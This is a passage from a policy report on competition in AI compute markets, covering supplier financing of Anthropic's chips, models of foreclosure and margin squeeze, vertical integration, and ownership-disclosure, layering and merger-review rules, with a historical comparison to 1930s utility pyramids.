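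Anthropic bears the risk first, because it owes the rent whether or not its customers want more computing. If it fails to pay, Broadcom covers any shortfall between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. With $50 billion outstanding, Broadcom's guarantee applies up to $36.25 billion. If the chips sell for $20 billion, Broadcom pays $16.25 billion, and the lenders are short by $13.75 billion, minus anything they recover from Anthropic. If the chips sell for $40 billion, Broadcom pays nothing and the lenders are short by $10 billion, again before any recovery from Anthropic. Broadcom's maximum liability is about $43 billion, which it would owe if the chips could not be sold at all.

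The weak point is the resale price of the TPUs. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA points out that TPUs are harder to re-lease than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer customers can use them. Anthropic is one of the largest users of TPUs outside Google, so if it could not pay its rent, demand for second-hand TPUs would probably be weak at the same time.

Broadcom also agreed in March 2026 to finance some of Anthropic's rent. Anthropic may issue Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes to cover eligible quarterly lease payments. Rijo explains that the 9% interest compounds instead of being payable in cash, so with yearly compounding, $1 billion of rent deferred for five years becomes a debt of $1.54 billion. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, and the debt after five years at that rate would be $1.84 billion. Broadcom could then also convert the notes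 at 85% of the market price, receiving about $1.18 of shares for every dollar it is due.

Broadcom earns money on the chips at the start. In exchange, it could owe the lenders up to $43 billion while holding $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, and it would lose money on both in the same circumstances. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom needs such arrangements to compete with Nvidia, which also helps some large customers get financing. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School notes that supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the financial system. Anthropic says money from its share offering could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of funding.

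## How a supplier that owns or backs a model developer can disadvantage rivals

Amazon earns money when Anthropic rents its machines, but might earn more if Anthropic's customers used Amazon's own models instead. Every compute provider with a model business has this conflict of interest. Such a provider can foreclose a rival by denying it capacity or supplying it on worse terms than the provider's own teams get. Foreclosure reduces the provider's compute sales, so it is profitable only if the provider gains more elsewhere than it loses on those sales.

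### Refusing to supply

Suppose a provider makes a profit of *u* on each unit of compute it rents to a rival developer. If it refuses the rival a unit, it loses *u*. The rival can then serve fewer customers, and a share *D* of those it loses switch to the provider's own model. They bring the provider the usual profit *u* on the compute they use, plus a profit *m* on the model. Refusal pays when

*D*(*u* + *m*) > *u*

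If *u* is 20, *m* is 40 and *D* is 0.5, the provider gives up 20 and gains 0.5 × 60 = 30. It breaks even when *D* equals *u*/(*u* + *m*), which is one-third with these numbers. At a *D* of 0.3 it would gain only 18, so it would do better to keep selling.

*D* depends mostly on the rival's alternatives. A rival loses few customers if it can rent the same capacity from Oracle or a neocloud within weeks, but it could lose many if it has tuned its software to a single provider's chips. *D* is also lower when several good models compete, because some of the customers who leave the rival go to a third company.

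Model developers have already refused to supply competitors. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes three cases involving Anthropic, whose commercial terms forbid customers to build competing products without its approval. Anthropic cut off the coding start-up Windsurf in 2025, when OpenAI was about to buy it, then OpenAI itself, and then xAI in January 2026. According to Brookings, whose donors include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, such refusals may not work, because an application developer can switch to another company's model or to a cheap open one from China.

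Open models are less useful for avoiding dependence on a compute supplier. The law review article *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* points out that they do nothing about concentration in chips and cloud services, because a company that downloads a free model still has to run it on somebody's machines.

An old objection to this argument is that the rival could pay more. If the rival earns 40 on each unit after paying for compute, it could raise the provider's profit from 20 to as much as 60 before losing money. The provider would earn only 30 by refusing, so any price that gives it a profit between 30 and 60 leaves both companies better off than a refusal. Contracts for large clusters are negotiated one by one, so such a deal is quite likely. But the rival then pays at least 10 more per unit than it would pay a supplier with no model of its own. Economists call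 this raising rivals' costs, and it suggests looking for worse terms more than for outright refusals.

### Worse service

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a company that sells access to its AI models and also runs its own application. The company chooses how good a service each outside developer gets, including its speed, its reliability and how much text the model can take in at once. It degrades the service when the customers it captures are worth more than the access fees it loses, the same trade-off as in the inequality above. The gap between its own service and its rivals' widens as its profit margin on the application rises, and narrows if access fees are higher or rivals leave more readily.

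In a two-period version of the model, the provider treats all developers equally until they have built their products on its service, then degrades the service until they are only just better off staying. If a developer could earn 100 elsewhere and moving would cost it 30, the provider can push its profit down to 70. This analysis covers access to AI models, but the same reasoning applies to compute, where moving is slow: OpenAI took well over a year to move to Azure.

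Besanson also estimates the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. I would not rely on these estimates.

Besanson assigned several of the inputs by judgement, and his results do not follow from his formula. With the values he lists for Google, his formula gives a quality of at most 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.08 for Google's service to itself, whatever its market share, so the gap cannot be 0.27. The direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

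### What a shareholding changes

If the provider owns a share *s* of the rival, and the rival earns *r* on each unit of compute, refusing the rival a unit costs the provider *u* + *s·r*, because its stake in the rival loses value too. If *r* is 40, a 25% stake raises the cost from 20 to 30, which equals the gain from refusing.

With these invented profits, Amazon's 14.7% of Anthropic's shares would raise its cost of disadvantaging Anthropic to 25.9, too little to protect Anthropic. Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI would raise the equivalent cost to 30.8, just enough to protect OpenAI. Fees from reselling a developer's models have the same effect as a stake, and a fee of 5 per unit, added to Amazon's stake, would be enough to protect Anthropic. Amazon's non-voting shares change its incentives as much as voting shares would, because votes don't affect the calculation.

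A stake also makes the provider compete less hard with its partner. Each customer it wins from the partner is worth 40 to its own model business but costs it *s·r* as a shareholder, which leaves a net gain of 34 with a 15% stake. The weaker competition benefits the partner but may not benefit customers.

The stake does not help other developers and can leave them worse off. Suppose the provider refuses to rent a unit of computing power to an outside developer, and 25% of that developer's customers move to the provider's own model while 40% move to the partner's. The provider gains 0.25 × 60 = 15 from its own model, which is less than the 20 it loses by not renting out the unit. If the partner rents its computing power from the provider, the partner's new customers bring the provider another 0.4 × 20 = 8, and the total of 23 makes refusal profitable. A 15% stake in the partner adds only 0.4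 × 6 = 2.4. In this example, the supply contract adds more to the incentive to refuse than the shares do, and a limit on shareholdings alone would not remove that incentive.

### When chips are scarce

The discussion so far has assumed that compute a supplier refuses to sell to a rival stands idle. In a shortage, another customer is waiting to buy it. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) describes hardware scarcity as a hard cap on sales, and notes that hyperscalers must choose between developing models, serving them and renting out chips according to the return on each.

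If the provider refuses a rival one unit during a shortage, it uses a share *D* of that unit to serve customers who switch to it, earning *u* + *m* per unit, and rents out the rest for the usual *u*. It earns *u* + *D·m* in total, compared with *u* from supplying the rival, so refusing is profitable whenever *D·m* is above zero. If only one in ten customers switches, the provider gains 0.1 × 40 = 4. If it had idle machines, it would need one in three to switch.

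A shortage also tends to raise *D*, because other suppliers are full too. A shareholding still gives the partner some protection that developers without a backer lack, since the provider loses *s·r* whether or not it can resell the unit. With a 15% stake that loss is 6, so refusing the partner is profitable only if more than 15% of the partner's customers would switch.

A shortage makes foreclosure cheap but also hard to prove, as the FTC's evidence on chip allocation in 2023 showed.

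### Margin squeeze

A provider can also supply its rival in full and still leave it no room to make a profit. Let *w* be the price the rival pays for compute, *P* the price at which the provider sells its own competing model, and *c* the other costs of offering a model. A margin squeeze occurs when

*P* − *w* < *c*

Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. Suppose a rival rents a chip for $4 an hour and generates 2 million tokens an hour on it, so compute costs $2 per million tokens. Its other costs are 80 cents per million. If the provider sells a comparable model for $2.50 per million tokens and the rival matches that price, the rival loses 30 cents on every million.

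This might still be fair competition. If the provider's model is better engineered and generates 4 million tokens an hour on the same chip, its compute costs only $1 per million tokens at the $4 rental price. The provider could pay its own rental price, cover the 80 cents and keep 70 cents. In that case, the rival loses money because its model is less efficient. A regulator has to ask whether a rival as efficient as the provider could survive at these prices, which depends on engineering data that only the companies hold.

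In the best-measured case in cloud computing, Amazon and Google pay Microsoft for the right to offer Windows Server, an operating system, and SQL Server, a database program, on their own clouds. The CMA found that they can pay more for some of these products than some of Microsoft's own cloud customers do. In those cases, Amazon and Google would take a loss on the software if they matched Microsoft's price.

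How much this matters depends on the software's share of the bill. The CMA's *Appendix T* takes each UK Azure customer's use of the software in 2024 and calculates what Microsoft would have paid for it at the prices it charges Amazon and Google. At Amazon's prices, Windows Server came to between 5% and 20% of an average customer's total Azure spending, depending on the customer's size, and between 50% and 80% of spending on the virtual machines that run Windows. The CMA gave more weight to the middle of the overall range because most customers choose a cloud for more than one machine but not for everything at once.

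The CMA said that Amazon's and Google's profit margins on bundles containing Microsoft's software were consistent with partial foreclosure, in which rivals are weakened but not driven out, but that margins alone could not settle the matter. Microsoft replied that its licensing does not foreclose Amazon and Google as effective competitors, and that the price comparison is meaningless because customers compare the combined price of a licence and a machine. In October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft's business software "strategic market status", which would allow the CMA to impose conduct rules, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

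Windows Server is the same product on every cloud, and the CMA could compel Microsoft to hand over its billing data. A similar test for frontier compute would be harder, because Gemini and a rival's model are different products and often run on different chips.

### Cross-subsidy

A provider can use profits from its cloud business to cover the costs of its model business, for example by charging its model team less for compute than it costs to provide. The subsidy for each hour on a chip is the cost of that hour minus the transfer price, which is the price one part of a corporate group charges another.

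Suppose the model team uses 100,000 chips for a year, or 876 million chip-hours. Each hour costs the provider $2.50, and it charges the team $1.50, so the subsidy is $876 million. But if outside customers would have paid $4 an hour for those chips, the subsidy measured against that price is $2.19 billion. The larger figure is right in a shortage, and the smaller one is right when the chips would otherwise sit idle, so the result depends heavily on how a regulator measures cost.

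Cross-subsidy is a more serious problem in a regulated utility than in the cloud. If a regulator sets a utility's prices from its reported costs, the utility can shift costs from its competitive business into the regulated one and make captive customers pay them. Cloud providers set their own prices, presumably at the most profitable level, so a loss in the model business gives them no reason to charge more.

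Any harm is therefore likely to be in the model market. Microsoft and AWS have earned returns above their cost of capital for years, and they can use those profits to keep model prices low for longer than a stand-alone developer could. So far the leading independent developers have not been short of money. Anthropic, for example, has raised $141.1 billion. The concern would be much stronger if investors lost interest in AI, because cloud profits would then be one of the few steady sources of funds.

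### The case for integration

When a supplier and the company it sells to both have market power, each adds its own markup, and end customers pay more than they would to a single monopolist. Economists call this double marginalisation. Suppose customers buy *Q* = 100 − *P* units of an AI service at a price of *P*, and the compute for each unit costs 20. An integrated firm's profit is (*P* − 20)(100 − *P*), which is highest at a price of 60, where it sells 40 units.

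If the firm is split into a compute provider and a developer, and the provider charges *w* per unit, the developer's best price is (100 + *w*)/2 and it sells (100 − *w*)/2 units. The provider earns (*w* − 20)(100 − *w*)/2, which is highest when *w* is 60. The developer adds its own markup and charges customers 80, so they buy only 20 units.

| | Two successive monopolists | One integrated firm | Two firms, 40-unit commitment |
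|---|---|---|---|
| Price of compute to the developer | 60 | No sale | 45 |
| Price to customers | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Units sold | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Provider's profit | 800 | 1,600 in total | 1,000 |
| Developer's profit | 400 | 1,600 in total | 600 |

The last column shows that a contract can achieve the same result without ownership. The provider offers compute at 45 if the developer commits to pay for 40 units. Once the developer has paid for them, it earns the most by selling all 40 at a price of 60. Both companies make more than before, and customers pay the lower price. Spending commitments can therefore be efficient, even though they also tie up a compute buyer's future business.

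Integration also lets a company design chips and models to fit each other, as Google does with its TPUs and Gemini. A developer can instead advise an outside chip designer, as some cloud providers' partners do. But each side then invests in something that is worth much less without the other, and may hold back for fear that its partner will exploit that dependence. Shared ownership or a long contract reduces that risk. Long contracts also make lenders more willing to finance data centres.

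In *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, Meyers and Bourreau (2025) judged that the hyperscalers' influence on AI competition had on balance been positive up to mid-2025. The hyperscalers' backing had made it much easier for developers to enter the market, and there was limited evidence that it had unduly constrained developers' choices. They also saw a risk of harm if relatively open platforms became more closed, and found that hyperscalers appeared to be winning an even larger share of AI developers' business than of ordinary cloud business. The project's supporters included Amazon, Microsoft and two national regulators.

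*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses the benefits and harms of a merger between a company that develops a model and a company that adapts it for customers. The merger removes the licence fee between them, so the combined firm puts more effort into adapting the model. But if the merger also ties the firm to its own model, it can no longer switch to a newcomer's model that might be cheaper to adapt. In this analysis, much of the harm comes from the tie, and a merged firm that could still use other models would keep more of the benefit.

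### Market power and how AI is priced

A company that sells through fixed fees can avoid double marginalisation, but those fees may have other drawbacks. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that imports AI from a foreign monopolist, which charges each firm that adopts AI a fixed access fee and a usage fee per unit. The usage fee raises the cost of everything those firms make, while the access fee reduces the number of firms because each must earn enough to cover it.

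In the model, the number of firms in the industry that uses AI is proportional to *Y*/(*F* + *φ*), where *Y* is national income, *F* is the other fixed cost of starting a firm and *φ* is the access fee. If the access fee equals the other fixed cost, there are half as many firms at any given income as there would be with no fee. If half of consumer spending goes to this industry, and a 1% rise in one firm's price relative to the others' cuts its relative sales by 3%, the loss of variety alone reduces real income by about 16%.

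The monopolist typically raises its fees until firms are barely willing to use AI. If a regulator caps one fee, the monopolist raises the other. Similarly, a compute provider whose hourly price was capped might demand larger minimum commitments or charge more for moving data. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that regulation has to cover both fees, but warn that restricting profits too aggressively could weaken the incentive to innovate.

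Athey and Scott Morton's economic model treats the whole AI industry as one supplier, so it cannot represent a cloud provider favouring its own AI model over a rival's. They leave for future research how prices at each layer affect what final customers pay. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) does examine vertical integration, and the risk that the market tips towards a few firms.

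### What nobody has measured

No public estimate of *D* exists for any pair of frontier developers. A researcher with usage data could estimate it by tracking where a developer's customers go during outages or when usage limits apply, because these leave the developer short of capacity for reasons unrelated to its rivals' strategy. Without such an estimate, it is impossible to say whether refusal would be profitable when machines are idle.

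The profit on renting out AI chips is also unknown. AWS's 38.7% margin covers its whole cloud business, including storage and databases. The CMA's *Appendix E* explains that even the regulator could not always isolate public cloud profits. Google does not publish a separate profit for Gemini or the price its model team pays for TPUs.

Besanson notes that public data do not systematically measure the gap between the service AI companies give themselves and the service they give outside developers. He proposes audits that compare response times, error rates and usage limits. For compute, an auditor would want to know when each customer received new chips, how large a cluster it could get, and how often its machines failed.

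Current investigations may produce some of this evidence. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, describes two American inquiries into suppliers that compete with their customers or could favour their own products. The FTC is reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses processor designs and now competes in data-centre chips. The Department of Justice is examining whether Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, would lock developers into Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has pledged to keep the site open to rival hardware.

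## Rules on ownership: finding the owner, limiting layers and reviewing minority stakes

An ownership rule must specify whether it counts votes, shares or unconverted notes, and Amazon's interest in Anthropic differs greatly depending on which is counted. Some laws require companies or shareholders to report who owns what. Others limit how many companies may stand between an owner and the business it ultimately owns, and merger laws let an authority examine a stake when someone buys it.

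### Existing reporting duties

US securities law requires anyone who comes to own more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to file a public statement, normally within five business days. The duty falls on the beneficial owner, the person who can vote or sell the shares, even if they are registered in someone else's name. Congress wrote the rule to warn investors of possible takeovers, so it doesn't cover non-voting shares. Amazon's Class N shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so Amazon probably doesn't have to file for them, however many it holds. Investors know Amazon's percentage stake because Anthropic disclosed it in its prospectus.

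Company-ownership registers are meant to expose the people behind small private companies that launder money or hide assets. British companies must name anyone who holds more than 25% of their shares or votes, or otherwise has significant influence over them. The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 created a non-public federal register with a similar 25% threshold. It exempted listed companies and most firms with more than 20 employees and $5 million in sales, so it never covered the large cloud companies.

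Critics object that such registers are expensive and that dishonest owners evade them. The US Treasury expected 32.6 million companies to spend $22.7 billion on the federal register in its first year, or about $700 each. In March 2025 it exempted every company formed in the United States. An owner can easily evade a register by dividing shares among relatives to stay under a 25% line, or by lying. The British registrar began compulsory identity checks only in late 2025.

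Some states have their own registers. Fox Rothschild's *NY Is First State to Mandate LLC Ownership Disclosures* describes New York's register for limited liability companies, a form that financing vehicles often take. Each company must report its beneficial owners' names, birth dates, addresses and identity document numbers, and companies that existed before 2026 have until 1 January 2027 to do so. But the New York law borrows federal definitions, so the Treasury's exemption appears to have narrowed it to companies formed abroad.

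The cost objection is weak for frontier compute, where a rule would cover perhaps a few dozen companies with large legal departments. The Treasury estimated a first-year cost of only about $2,600 even for a company with complicated ownership. Lying is also less of a worry with listed companies, which risk prosecution for it. But they can legally avoid disclosure just as effectively by holding an interest in a form that the rule doesn't count.

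### What the frontier AI laws require

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act contains an ownership statement written for AI companies. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to large frontier developers. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), these are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

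The enacted text, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file with a new office in the state's financial regulator. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more or has done so in the past five years. If either is publicly traded, the list covers only holders of 50% or more. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the model is transferred to a new owner or the information changes materially.

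The disclosure threshold rises from 5% for private companies to 50% for listed ones, which removes most of what a competition authority would want to see. As a private company, Anthropic would have had to name Amazon and Google, but since its share sale in November 2026 it need not name either. It may have to name its founders' company, which has most of the votes on ordinary matters, but the Act does not define "beneficially own" or "interest", so this depends on whether votes count. If OpenAI files as a private company, it would have to name Microsoft, which holds roughly 27%. The legislature may have assumed that federal filings already reveal the large shareholders of listed companies, but they do not reveal those without votes.

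A compute provider has to file only if it also trains frontier models, and developers don't have to report their supply contracts or their debts to suppliers. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed. The Act excludes only contact details from publication, which suggests the office could also publish the owners' names. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the office's running costs. The daily fine adds up to $365,000 over a full year, which is about what Anthropic earned every three minutes at its third-quarter pace.

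California's SB 53 does not require an ownership statement, but ownership affects which developers have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework. These duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue (Mayer Brown, 2025). The statutory text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines an affiliate as a person controlling, controlled by or under common control with the developer, through any number of intermediaries. The definition sets no percentage for control, and New York's uses the same words.

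Suppose a start-up has $40 million of revenue. If a cloud company with $100 billion of revenue holds most of the start-up's votes, the start-up is a large developer. If the cloud company holds 30% of the votes and scattered investors hold the rest, the start-up's status depends on how a court interprets "control". If the cloud company's shares carry no votes, its revenue almost certainly isn't counted, even if it provided most of the start-up's funding. Adding affiliates' revenue therefore works well for subsidiaries but badly for partnerships like those the FTC studied. It makes no difference to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose own revenue is far above the $500 million threshold.

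### Following a stake through a chain of companies

Large groups seldom hold an asset directly. Suppose A holds 60% of B, B holds 50% of C, and C holds 40% of D, which runs data centres. A's economic share of D, meaning its share of D's profits, is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12%. But a regulator could also check each link in the chain for control. If a holding of 25% or more counts as control, A controls B, B controls C and C controls D, so A controls D. Under this test, someone could control D through three links of exactly 25% with only about 1.6% of its profits.

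Other methods are in use too, and the same chain gives four different results.

| Method | A's position in D |
|---|---|
| Multiply every link | 12% |
| Multiply, but treat any link above 50% as full ownership (US broadcasting rules) | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% |
| Require a majority at every link above the last (the British register) | None, because B's 50% of C is not a majority |
| Require 25% at every link | Controller |

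The right method depends on what a regulator wants to know. A bears 12% of any loss D suffers, so 12% is the figure to use when working out whether A would gain by harming D. The link-by-link test is a better guide to who can tell D what to buy. If A controls D but bears only 12% of its losses, A can profit at other shareholders' expense. For example, if A makes D overpay by $100 million for equipment from a company that A owns outright, A gains $100 million and loses $12 million through the chain. The outside shareholders of B, C and D lose the other $88 million.

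The link-by-link test can also miss an owner who splits a stake between companies. If A owns all of two shell companies and each has 20% of D, neither shell reaches the 25% threshold, although A's economic share of D is 40%. To catch this, a rule has to add up A's shares through all the paths to D before applying its threshold.

Ramzanali's sample bill applies a 25% threshold to shares, profits, assets on dissolution and the power to appoint directors, so an owner cannot avoid it by swapping one kind of interest for another. The bill also uses the US government's test for reviewing foreign investment, under which anyone able to decide a company's important matters controls it, whatever the percentage. A looser term in the bill, "beneficial interest", has no percentage threshold and covers anyone with access to a company's competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect its strategic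 decisions. Amazon would stay under the 25% threshold even if it converted all its Anthropic notes. But a cloud provider that received its partner's weekly revenue trends, as at least one did in the FTC's study, would probably have a beneficial interest.

### The utility pyramids and the 1935 Act

American electricity companies used the gap between control and economic share on a large scale in the 1920s. By 1932 eight holding companies controlled about 73% of the privately owned industry, mostly through pyramids, in which one holding company controlled another, and so on down to the utilities that ran the power stations.

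A founder can control a pyramid of companies with very little money. Suppose each company raises half its capital from bonds, a quarter from non-voting preferred shares, and a quarter from ordinary voting shares. About half the voting shares, or an eighth of the capital, is enough for control. A holding company can then control a $1 billion utility with $125 million, a second holding company can control the first with $15.6 million, and the founder can control the second with about $2 million.

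The same structure magnifies profits and losses. If the bonds and preferred shares cost 5% a year and the utility earns 6% on its assets, its voting shares earn 9%. The first holding company's assets are those shares, so its own voting shares earn 21%, and the second holding company's earn 69%. If the utility's return falls from 6% to 4%, its voting shares earn only 1%. The first holding company then earns 1% on its assets but owes bond interest equal to 2.5% of them, so it defaults. Samuel Insull's utility group, one of the largest, collapsed in 1932.

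Holding companies also profited by selling management, engineering and construction services to the utilities beneath them at a markup, which households paid through regulated electricity prices. In a 1946 decision, the Supreme Court quoted an earlier finding that pyramiding was perhaps the most serious defect in how holding companies were organised.

The US *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) power over these groups. It presumed that anyone with at least 10% of a utility's votes was a holding company. Holding companies had to register, get approval to issue securities or buy other utilities, and stop borrowing from the utilities they controlled. Service companies within a group had to supply its utilities at cost. Each group had to shrink, with some exceptions, to a single connected electricity system, and could keep at most two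 tiers of holding companies above its operating utilities. The A–B–C–D chain, with a utility at the bottom, has three tiers of holding companies, so A would have had to sell out or merge with a company below it.

Burns (1938), in *The Simplification of Holding Company Systems*, told the American Bar Association that simplification meant removing intermediate holding companies, redistributing votes and redrawing the country's utility map. That took a long time. The SEC ordered the dissolution of American Power & Light and Electric Power & Light, two middle-tier companies in the Electric Bond and Share group, after finding that their existence needlessly complicated the group and distributed voting power unfairly (*American Power & L. Co. v. Securities and Ex. Com'n*, First Circuit, 1944). The companies fought the order up to the Supreme Court, which upheld it in 1946, eleven years after the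 Act. Between 1938 and 1958 the number of registered holding companies fell from 216 to 18.

Historians disagree about how much good the 1935 Act did. Kandel, Kosenko, Morck and Yafeh (2019) found that pyramids, once common across American industry, had largely disappeared by 1950. They link this to the Act, along with new taxes on dividends paid between companies, investor protection laws and other reforms. Mahoney (2012) studied share prices from the period when Congress was debating the Act and found little sign that the pyramids had systematically drained money from outside shareholders. If he is right, the main harm was to electricity customers and to investors who had not understood the leverage, and stricter accounting and disclosure might have prevented much of it.

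The Act also came into conflict with federal merger policy. It required a group's utilities to be interconnected, which favoured buying a neighbour, while the federal energy regulator discouraged mergers within one market. Together, the two policies made acquisitions difficult to complete (Melnyk and Lamb, *PUHCA's Gone*, 2006). SEC staff recommended repeal in *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995), provided that regulators kept access to the companies' books. By then, according to Cal Corporate Law's *The PUHCA, A Long Time Passing*, the SEC was mostly reviewing applications and examining companies for misallocated costs and weak internal controls. Congress repealed the Act in 2005, with effect from February 2006, and gave federal and state energy regulators rights to inspect the companies' books.

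Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway held about 80% of the economic interest in the utility group MidAmerican but kept its votes just under the 10% line. It converted its non-voting shares within days of the rule's repeal. Investors in Anthropic hold non-voting shares for other reasons, but a new rule based on votes would give other investors a reason to do the same.

### Caps on layers, and what they would do to data-centre vehicles

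India has had a general cap on layers of subsidiaries since September 2017. A company may have no more than two, not counting one layer of wholly owned subsidiaries. Banks, insurers, larger finance companies and government companies are exempt, and an Indian company may buy a foreign group with more layers if that country's law permits them. Companies that already had too many layers could keep them but not add more. The government wanted to stop owners from hiding money in strings of shell companies. In 2016, a committee it appointed to review company law had recommended dropping the restriction because it got in the way of ordinary business structures.

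India counts a company as a subsidiary if its parent controls the board or holds more than half the votes. In the A–B–C–D chain only B clearly qualifies, so the chain easily meets the Indian cap, although it broke the American one. The percentage that defines a layer can make a cap strict or almost meaningless.

Data-centre financing uses layers of companies for practical reasons. Lenders usually want the buildings or chips held by a company that does nothing else, so that creditors of the rest of the group have no claim on them. They often want a second company above it whose only asset is the first company's shares, so that they can seize the whole project in one step after a default. A third company lets lenders who accept more risk finance the same project and be repaid after the others. A two-layer cap would allow the first two companies and prohibit the third, but the lenders could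 set the same order of repayment by contract.

A cap on ownership layers would do little about the two largest vehicles described earlier. Meta owns only 20% of the venture that holds its Hyperion site, so the venture isn't a subsidiary under a majority test or a 25% test. It would count under the 1935 threshold of 10% if Meta's share of the votes matched its share of the equity. Anthropic owns none of the $63 billion company that will buy its TPUs. Leases tie Meta and Anthropic to these vehicles, and Meta and Broadcom have also given guarantees. If a cap made ownership chains harder to use, companies would probably rely more on contracts like these, which are harder to trace.

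The case for copying the 1935 tier limit is fairly weak. Unlike Insull, AI groups do not control huge assets through a small share of voting capital. Their more worrying resemblance to the pyramids is that they have debt at several levels that depends on the same customers. A filing that listed every company in a chain, with its debts and guarantors, would give regulators more information at less cost. The 1935 Act's at-cost rule for affiliates, which limited what the owner at the top could take out, is a better precedent.

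### Stakes that fall short of control

A cloud company can tie itself to a developer through a single direct shareholding, with no companies in between. Authorities usually review such deals under merger law, but they have found it hard to use. According to Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, the UK's CMA identified more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments in an "interconnected web" around Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The CMA then examined five AI partnerships under its merger powers and blocked none.

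The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took about 15 months, until March 2025, to reach its decision on Microsoft and OpenAI. British law recognises three levels of influence over a company: material influence, control in practice, and outright control. Moving up a level counts as a merger. The CMA believed that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 and had not gained control since, so there was no new merger to investigate. It was years too late to review the 2019 step because it normally has four months after a deal becomes public. It said the decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

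Microsoft first invested in OpenAI when OpenAI had hardly any sales, and the sum was small by Microsoft's standards. By the time OpenAI became important, Microsoft had long had influence over it. Amazon's funding of Anthropic raises a similar problem because it comes in instalments. An authority that examined each instalment separately might never find one that changed much, so a rule should treat linked investments as one transaction.

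Sales thresholds cause the other gap. Under the EU's main test, a merger needs approval only if the companies have joint worldwide sales above €5 billion and at least two of them each have EU sales above €250 million. A lower alternative test still requires two companies to have EU sales above €100 million each. A target with few sales falls outside both tests, however large the buyer is. The thresholds are based on last year's sales, but the buyer of an AI start-up is paying for sales or technology it expects years later. The CMA dropped its inquiry into Amazon and Anthropic in 2024 partly because Anthropic's UK sales were below £70 million.

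Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software distributes work among AI chips, was too small to meet the EU thresholds. Italy can call in smaller deals, and it referred this one to the European Commission, which accepted the case on 31 October 2024 and approved the deal that December. Nvidia then sued over the Commission's decision to accept the case. CNA's *Nvidia takes EU antitrust regulators to court for probing AI startup Run:ai* explains that the EU's highest court had ruled in September 2024 that the Commission may not take referrals from countries that lack the power to review a deal themselves. Italy had such a power, so the dispute is over whether a power this loosely defined is enough.

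In its application, summarised by EUR-Lex, Nvidia asks the General Court to annul the Commission's acceptance of Italy's referral. At the hearing in March 2026, judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the Italian call-in in Italy's courts, Boyce (2026) reported in *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*. The court is due to rule on 16 December 2026. The Run:ai deal stands either way, but a win for Nvidia would close the Commission's best remaining route to reviewing small deals, at least until an appeal. Weil, in *Catch me if you can*, expects a Commission defeat to increase calls to amend the merger rules, such as by lowering the thresholds.

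The ruling could affect the much larger purchase of Hugging Face, which Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 and expects to close in the first half of 2027. The $12.93 billion price is far above the level at which US law requires advance notice. The European test is based on sales, and Hugging Face, which hosts most of its models free, may well have EU sales below €100 million. In that case, the Commission could review the deal only if a member state with jurisdiction referred it.

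NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Justice Department is asking about the deal, Nvidia's investments and whether Nvidia has put pressure on customers. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports a concern that Nvidia could keep the Hugging Face site open to everyone and still arrange for its models to run fastest on Nvidia hardware, which Nvidia's promise to support all chips might not cover.

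Basing merger notification thresholds on the value of the deal instead of sales would close part of the gap. Germany and Austria already do this, though Germany also requires the target to have substantial activity there, and its competition authority decided in 2023 that OpenAI had too little when Microsoft invested. US law also uses deal value, with a threshold of roughly $130 million, but it generally exempts non-voting shares and convertible notes that the holder has not yet converted. Amazon could therefore invest billions in Anthropic without notifying anyone in advance, although the authorities can still sue over any share purchase that may substantially lessen competition.

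In 2014 the European Commission proposed that companies notify it of certain minority stakes, but it later abandoned the plan. The rule would have covered stakes above about 20% in a competitor, supplier or customer, and stakes between 5% and 20% that came with additional links, such as a board seat or access to sensitive commercial information. Amazon's 14.7% stake would probably have fallen into the second group. The argument against such a rule is that developers raise money quickly and cloud companies have been among their main backers, as Meyers and Bourreau stressed. A duty to notify without waiting for approval would delay investors little. It would also give authorities a record from the first investment, which the CMA lacked in OpenAI's case.

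### Limits on foreign owners

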